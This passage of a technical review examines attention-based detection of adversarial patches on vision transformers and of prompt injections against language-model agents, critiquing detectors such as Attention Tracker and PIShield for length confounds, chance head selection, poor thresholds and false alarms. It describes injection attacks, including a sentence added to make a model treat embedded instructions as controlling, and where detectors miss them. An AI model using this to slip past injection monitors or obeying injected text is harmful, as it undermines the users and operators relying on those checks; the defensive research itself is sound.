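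One possible explanation is that the code used the averaged weights themselves as distances. The average weight in an unmasked text of n tokens is 1/n, so lengthening a text from 77 to 91 tokens would lower it from 0.013 to 0.011. If this guess about the code is right, a prefix of ordinary length could produce a shift of the reported size.

Five of the six models are also encoders, which don't write replies, so the attacks could not have made them obey or underperform in the way the paper describes. (The paper labels its example outputs as illustrative rather than actual.) The differences therefore reflect how these models process the added text, not what happens inside a model when an attack succeeds.

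### Adversarial patches

A typical vision transformer divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 squares and turns each into a token. It also has a class token, which collects information from the other tokens and determines the predicted label. An attacker can change the pixels freely within a small region, called an adversarial patch, or change the whole image too faintly for people to notice. A patch that covers exactly one square takes up 0.5% of the image but determines all the image information that enters the model through that square's token. The class token and the tokens for all the other squares can attend to this token in every layer.

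In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared DeiT-small, a vision transformer, with ResNet50, a convolutional network that they trained in the same way. One adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. When they instead applied ordinary image corruptions to 32 squares, DeiT-small was more robust, with an error rate of 1.8% compared with 3.7% for ResNet50. In their rollout maps, DeiT's attention moved towards adversarial patches and away from corrupted squares, so a disturbance doesn't attract attention merely by being unusual.

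However, they show this only in example pictures. Their quantitative results use the gradient at each pixel instead of attention weights. An adversarial patch accounted for 2.0% of the total gradient in DeiT-small and 0.4% in ResNet50. For DeiT-small, the largest gradient in the image fell inside the patch in only 8.3% of cases.

They also tried dividing the attention scores by a number above 1 before the softmax, which makes attention denser and limits how much any single square can dominate. This made DeiT harder to fool and barely reduced its accuracy on clean images. The change had little effect on Swin, a vision transformer whose tokens attend only within local windows, but Swin was already about as robust as the convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues' defence against jailbreaks made attention sparser instead.

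In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) give a reason to expect that ordinary attacks will hardly change attention. A small change to the input alters a head's output through both the attention weights and the value vectors. Using gradients on a natural image, they found that the effect through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the effect through the value vectors. An attack guided by gradients would therefore work mainly through the value vectors.

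This result is in tension with the rollout maps of Gu, Tresp and Qin, where patches drew attention without being designed to. The two results may still be compatible, because the gradients were measured for tiny changes to a clean image, whereas the patches could have any pixel values and were optimised for up to 10,000 steps. The factor of 20 is also based on medians over tokens and heads, so some heads may be much more sensitive.

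Lovisotto and colleagues then designed patches to draw attention. On 1,000 images, the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B was 85.0% without an attack, 13.5% with an ordinary patch and 2.6% with an attention-drawing one. The difference between the patches was smaller for DeiT-B, whose accuracy was 36.0% with the ordinary patch and 33.7% with the attention-drawing one. In one version of DETR, an object detector, a patch optimised only to redirect attention in the first encoder layer lowered average precision from 54% to 2%, while an ordinary patch lowered it to 32%. This is fairly direct evidence that redirecting attention can cause a failure, although the patch also changes its token's value vector.

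More recent papers disagree about how general the effect is. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) treats increased attention to the patch as the mechanism of these attacks. *IAP* (2025) studied patches designed to be invisible and found that the brightest point of a GradCAM map often lay outside the patch, in up to 81.3% of cases for a Swin model. GradCAM uses gradients to mark the regions that support a prediction and doesn't measure attention weights. A patch can also receive unusually high attention without being the brightest point. Still, a detector that only looks for the brightest point would probably miss many such patches.

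### Faint changes across the whole image

In *ViTGuard*, Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024) tested an attention-based detector on both kinds of altered image. ViTGuard hides random squares of an image and fills them in with a model trained on clean images. It then runs the original and the reconstruction through the classifier and compares the class token's rollout values. These should be similar for a benign image and differ more for an adversarial one, because the reconstruction may remove some of the attack. Comparing each image with its own reconstruction reduces the effect of the image's subject on the score.

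A second version of the detector compares the class token's vectors instead. The table gives the range of AUROCs over three datasets and two models:

| Attack | Area changed | Attention | Class-token vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a single step | Whole image | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| PGD, many steps | Whole image | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| SGM, transferred from another model | Whole image | 0.90–0.99 | 0.75–0.99 |
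| CW, which keeps the change small | Whole image | 0.85–0.97 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Patch-Fool | About 2% of the squares | 0.93–1.00 | 0.78–1.00 |
| Attention-Fool | About 2% of the squares | 0.92–1.00 | 0.76–1.00 |

Faint changes across the whole image therefore alter attention. The attention signal was weakest for CW, which the class-token vectors detected almost perfectly, so CW changed the vectors more clearly than the attention. For patches, attention did better on the hardest dataset.

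However, Lovisotto and colleagues' Attention-Fool and *Patch-Fool* (2022) both target the attention mechanism, which gives the detector an advantage. The high AUROCs show that ViTGuard can find patches designed to change attention, but it might do worse on ordinary patches.

For whole-image attacks, the detector may be responding to noise in general. A competing method that was trained on adversarial examples and uses only pixel statistics scored 1.00 on FGSM and 0.97 to 0.98 on PGD with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but only about 0.55 on patches. Adding random noise of the same strength to benign images would show how much of the attention difference is specific to attacks. ViTGuard also isn't entirely independent of known attacks, because Sun, Nwodo and colleagues chose the layer that best detected FGSM on validation images. This was the last layer for two datasets and the second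 layer for the other.

Other detectors for vision transformers use internal features instead of attention weights. *Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a single linear layer on the class token's output and reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00 on six attacks. Its rollout maps for a picture of an eagle show that attention changes under attack, but the detector doesn't use those maps. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patch detectors built on a vision transformer's features generalized better to new kinds of patch than those built on a convolutional network's features. Neither result shows that attention weights would work as well. *DetectViT* (2026) does use attention weights, and looks for backdoor triggers by measuring how much attention entropy varies between the heads of a layer.

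*Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that a faint change to a whole image, designed to target the encoder's attention, disrupts that attention and makes object detectors less accurate. Like the attention-drawing patches, this attack manipulates attention deliberately, so it doesn't show how an ordinary attack affects attention.

Sparse attention may also be a sign that an image is vulnerable to attack rather than that it has been attacked. *PatchGuard* (2025) sorted brain scans into five groups by how widely tokens spread their attention in the last layer, and found that attacks were less effective on the groups with denser attention. A detector that flags sparse attention could therefore raise false alarms on clean images that are easy to attack.

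## From a measured difference to a working detector

A difference in attention between attacked and clean inputs shows that attacks are detectable only if the attack itself causes the difference, rather than its wording, length or formatting. For example, a detector may flag clean images because their attention is naturally sparse, which is a real difference that no attack caused. With hundreds of heads to choose from, the ones that show the difference must not do so by chance. The detector's threshold must also work on other models, applications and prompt lengths, and the false alarms must be few enough for someone to check.

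### What else differs between attacks and benign inputs

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied prompt-injection detectors for AI agents in AgentDojo. In the usual test, a detector must distinguish moments when an agent has just read an injected instruction from other moments in the same attacked conversations, which are labeled benign. They trained a logistic regression on only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. Without access to the text or the model's internals, it reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. Probes trained on the model's hidden states scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so most of their apparent success could have come from position and length.

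They then tested a standard probe on inputs that all came from the same point in the same task. It followed the recipe of *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which reads the hidden state just before the agent replies. They also trained a second probe with extra benign examples, which included the same conversations without the injection and harmless notices in the attack's formatting. The table gives the median share flagged over six models, in applications that the probes had seen in training:

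| Input | Correct result | Standard probe | Probe with matched benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack request without its formatting | Flag | 98% | 96% |
| Same conversation without the injection | Don't flag | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | Don't flag | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | Don't flag | 90% | 33% |

The standard probe distinguished conversations containing injections from the same conversations without them with an AUROC of 0.87, so it had learned something about injections. At its default threshold, however, it responded mostly to the point in the conversation and to text that looked like an instruction. The second probe also used a better classifier, but that explains little of the drop in false alarms. When trained on the original data, the better classifier still flagged 59% of the conversations without an injection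 and 95% of the harmless notices.

These probes use hidden states, but attention detectors need the same controls because longer data and harmless notices also reduce the attention weight on the user's instruction.

Word-count baselines test whether a detector needs the model's internals. On one benchmark for *Spectral Guardrails*, TF-IDF reached an AUROC of 0.95, so that benchmark can't show that attention adds much. Even pairing each attack with the same conversation without the injection may not solve this problem. On such pairs from AgentDojo, a TF-IDF classifier did at least as well as Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe. The attacks follow a few templates and reuse one attacker account per application, so their wording is easy to recognise.

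Scrambling the injected text is another useful control, because it keeps roughly the same characters but destroys the request. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a hidden-state probe for an agent that uses a computer through screenshots. The probe separated injections from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC between injections and scrambled text was 0.489, slightly below chance, so it had apparently learned to detect added text.

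Paraphrasing can remove differences in style, but only if researchers paraphrase both classes. In the email dataset from Kawasaki and Lee, a language model rewrote only the benign emails. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise the rewriting instead of the absence of an injection. Paraphrasing the attacks with the same model, while keeping their injections intact, would test for this.

Differences between data sources can have a similar effect. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained hidden-state probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the right answer. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912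 when the test dataset was left out of training. Standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, did not close the gap.

### Picking heads by chance

Suppose researchers test whether each of a model's 1,024 attention heads behaves differently under attack, and accept any head with a p-value below 0.05. If attacks affect none of the heads, each still has a 5% chance of passing, so about 51 will pass. Readers could be convinced by a paper that presents these false positives as "injection heads".

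The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here a head would need a p-value below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses heads with small real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.00005, and accepts that head and all those before it. On average, at most 5% of the accepted heads are false positives if the tests are independent or correlated in certain ways.

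Neither correction gives a fair estimate of how well the chosen heads detect attacks. With 25 attacks and 25 benign inputs, a useless head's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the best of 1,024 independent useless heads would typically score about 0.77. Researchers can avoid this inflated score by choosing heads on one part of the data, setting the threshold on a second part and measuring performance once on a third. Related inputs have to stay in the same part, because otherwise a benign conversation in the test set may have a near copy in one of the other parts. Repeating the whole selection many times with shuffled attack and benign labels also shows how high a score it can produce from noise.

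The differences used to select Attention Tracker's heads are too large to be due to chance. Its rule requires a gap of eight standard deviations, which is about 31 standard errors with 30 inputs in each group. Bonferroni's correction would require only four or five. The heads do respond to attacks on the short sentences used for selection, but they may be the wrong heads for other text.

Kawasaki and Lee found evidence of this in Qwen2-1.5B. They trained a linear classifier that gives every head its own weight, and compared the weights it learned from different datasets. On deepset and on their emails, almost all the useful heads attended less to the user's instruction under attack, the pattern Attention Tracker relies on. On AgentDojo, 42% of heads attended to it more. Attention Tracker's rule discards such heads, even when AgentDojo examples are used to select heads.

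The weights learned on AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those learned on other datasets. Weights from two random resamples of AgentDojo had a similarity of 0.80, so the small sample does not explain the whole difference. The small sample does make individual heads unreliable, and about a quarter had no stable direction.

A more flexible classifier made overfitting worse. When Kawasaki and Lee also modelled the correlations between heads, the AUROC on held-out AgentDojo examples rose from 0.88 to 0.92, but on InjecAgent it fell from 0.84 to 0.41. Qwen2-1.5B has more than 56,000 pairs of heads, but they had only 51 AgentDojo inputs. The overfitting did not show up on the held-out examples because they came from the same dataset as the training examples.

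### Thresholds on new inputs

A detector can rank inputs well within each dataset and still fail with a single threshold for all of them. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, tested Attention Tracker on short and long texts:

| Texts | Benign flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (short) | 0% | 53% |
| Dolly (short) | 0% | 76% |
| MMLU (short) | 0% | 59% |
| BoolQ (short) | 0% | 100% |
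| Musique (long) | 99% | 0% |
| NarrativeQA (long) | 98% | 0% |

On these data, Attention Tracker came close to sorting texts by length. No single threshold kept both false positive and false negative rates low, even across the four short datasets.

Part of the cause may be how the software computes the focus score. According to Kawasaki and Lee, Attention Tracker's public code divides the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the data. The score therefore excludes any attention sink outside those two parts, but it is sensitive to the length of the data. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 20-token instruction would score 0.20 with 80 tokens of data and 0.01 with 1,980. Hung and colleagues found that length had only a slight effect, but they tested one model over a limited range of lengths.

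One remedy is to set the threshold on normal traffic from the application where the detector will run. Kale and Vishwanath compared this with a threshold from the training applications, choosing each so that the detector flagged 1% of normal tool outputs. These are the median shares of successful attacks caught in new applications:

| Detector | Threshold from training applications | Threshold from the new application |
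|---|---|---|
| Probe with matched benign examples | 82% | 74% |
| TF-IDF with the same training data | 38% | 87% |

Which detector looks better therefore depends on where the threshold comes from. Setting the threshold on the new application's traffic requires no examples of attacks, but the traffic has to be mostly free of them, because undetected attacks in the sample would push the threshold up.

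Moving a detector to another model is harder because the new model's heads have no direct counterparts in the old one, so researchers have to select heads again. Even for measures that average over heads, such as Noël's high-frequency energy ratio, a threshold set on one model gave results close to chance on several others.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs, the detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 benign inputs. Fewer than 2% of its 5,090 alarms are real attacks.

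For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall at that rate. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches only about 58% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 22%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% also takes about 3,000 benign inputs, even if none of them triggers a false alarm, and many of the studies of attention have far fewer.

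A slower but more accurate check can examine whatever the first detector flags. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 90 attacks and about 250 benign inputs would remain, so about a quarter of the remaining alarms would be attacks. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since an email full of legitimate instructions may trigger both.

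Kale and Vishwanath estimate how much checking such a system would require for a million tool outputs, 1% of which contain attacks. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 outputs to the second check, while the probe with matched benign examples would send 74,000. At one second per output, the second check would take about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the other.

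The recall in these calculations is probably also optimistic. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that many defences that do well on a fixed set of attacks fail once the attacks are adjusted to them.

### Attention weights or hidden states

Zou and colleagues' detector, PIShield, applies a logistic regression to the last token's hidden state at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether a text contains an instruction. They trained it on 20,000 texts, half with an inserted instruction. It does not need the user's original request. On average, it flagged 0.5% of benign texts and missed 1.4% of attacks, while Attention Tracker flagged 33% and missed 55%.

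The comparison favours PIShield in two ways. Its training texts were up to 10,000 words long, whereas Attention Tracker normally selects its heads on single sentences. The benign test texts were meant to contain no instructions, which suits a detector designed to detect any instruction. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag legitimate instructions, and Jia and colleagues built AlignSentinel to address this problem.

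Kawasaki and Lee trained one classifier on hidden states and another on all attention heads, using the same data. On test examples from the training dataset, the hidden-state classifier was slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.92. On examples from a different dataset, it fell to 0.58 and the attention classifier fell to 0.79. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that hidden states contain more detail about particular words, which makes overfitting easier. However, they used only the last layer, and Zou and colleagues found that the last layer was not the best one for detecting injections, so a middle layer might have transferred better.

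The two kinds of detector may also respond to different things. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five detectors to the same prompts and compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 benign inputs in the same template. They split the attacks by whether the model followed them. Three of the detectors had these AUROCs:

| Detector | Qwen3.6-35B, followed | Qwen3.6-35B, not followed | Gemma-4-26B, followed | Gemma-4-26B, not followed |
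|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Hidden-state exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PIShield, adapted | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Attention Tracker and PIShield both scored 0.79 over all attacks on Qwen, but their strengths are opposite. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield detects that an injection is present, and that a model may resist an attack because the attack is easy to recognise. Attention Tracker may be closer to measuring whether the injected text influences the response. That would fit Hung and colleagues' account, although an association between attention and attack success doesn't show that the attention weights cause the success.

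The attacks that succeeded may also differ in wording or length from those that failed. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey strengthened some failed attacks with a sentence telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. This sentence could itself draw attention. It appears in 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about as large on Qwen, so the added sentence can't be the main reason for that advantage.

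A detector's training labels matter as well as the choice between attention and hidden states. *BASIS* (2026) trains sparse probes on attention ratios from individual heads, with separate labels for whether an injection is present and whether it succeeds. Gupta and Tembey report that the presence probe separated attacks from benign inputs perfectly, but had an AUROC of only 0.71 for telling successful attacks from failed ones. A probe trained on success labels reached 0.95. An operator who wants to stop an agent before it obeys an attacker would therefore do better with success labels, while one who wants to find malicious web pages needs to catch failed attacks too.

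### Access and computing cost

These methods don't work directly on a closed model, because its users can see its outputs but not its attention weights or hidden states. *DriftNet* (2026) avoids the problem by analysing only the log of an agent's actions. Another option is to run the same text through an open model, as Zou and colleagues propose for PIShield. The open model's internals can help show whether a text contains an injection, but they are weaker evidence of whether the closed model will follow it, because the two models may respond differently to the same attack.

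Even operators of open models may not have the attention weights available. Fast attention kernels, the low-level routines that most deployed systems use, calculate a head's output in blocks and never store its full attention pattern. Storing it requires a slower routine and a lot of memory. In Kawasaki and Lee's measurements, a 2,048-token prompt needed 1.7 GB without a detector, 2.2 GB with hidden states and 9.6 GB with attention patterns. The size of a pattern grows with the square of the prompt length, so storing all of them for 16,384 tokens would take about 500 GB.

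Attention Tracker uses only the last row of each attention pattern. For Qwen2-1.5B and 2,048 tokens, that is about 690,000 weights instead of 1.4 billion. Kawasaki and Lee suggest computing only this row, which would avoid most of the memory use, but they did not implement it. Spectral measures cannot use this shortcut because they depend on the whole graph. Speed is less of an obstacle than memory. Zou and colleagues measured 0.038 seconds per input for Attention Tracker and 0.033 seconds for PIShield, compared with about a second for asking another language model to look for an injection.

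### Detection without explanation

A detector can pass all these tests even if its features do not explain why an attack works. That may be enough for screening emails. But if an injection could succeed only by drawing attention in certain heads, then every successful injection, including kinds nobody has seen yet, would have to change those heads' attention weights. Without causal evidence that attacks depend on such a change, a detector's test results apply only to attacks and benign inputs like those it was tested on.

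Alarms also become harder to investigate. Fomin broke hidden states down into features meant to be easier to interpret and looked at which ones contributed most to a probe's decisions. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the top features relied on particular datasets being in the training data. Giving those features less importance changed the order of the 20 leading features for about 98% of prompts. The original list was therefore partly a description of the benchmark. The revised list is more stable, but it still explains the probe's decision rather than the language model's behaviour.

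A detector without a causal explanation doesn't show how to fix the vulnerability. Ben-Tov and colleagues could stop most jailbreak suffixes by shrinking the largest attention weights on the user's text, because those weights helped the attacks succeed. If a head only responds to an attack that works through a different mechanism, suppressing that head would remove the warning without stopping the attack.
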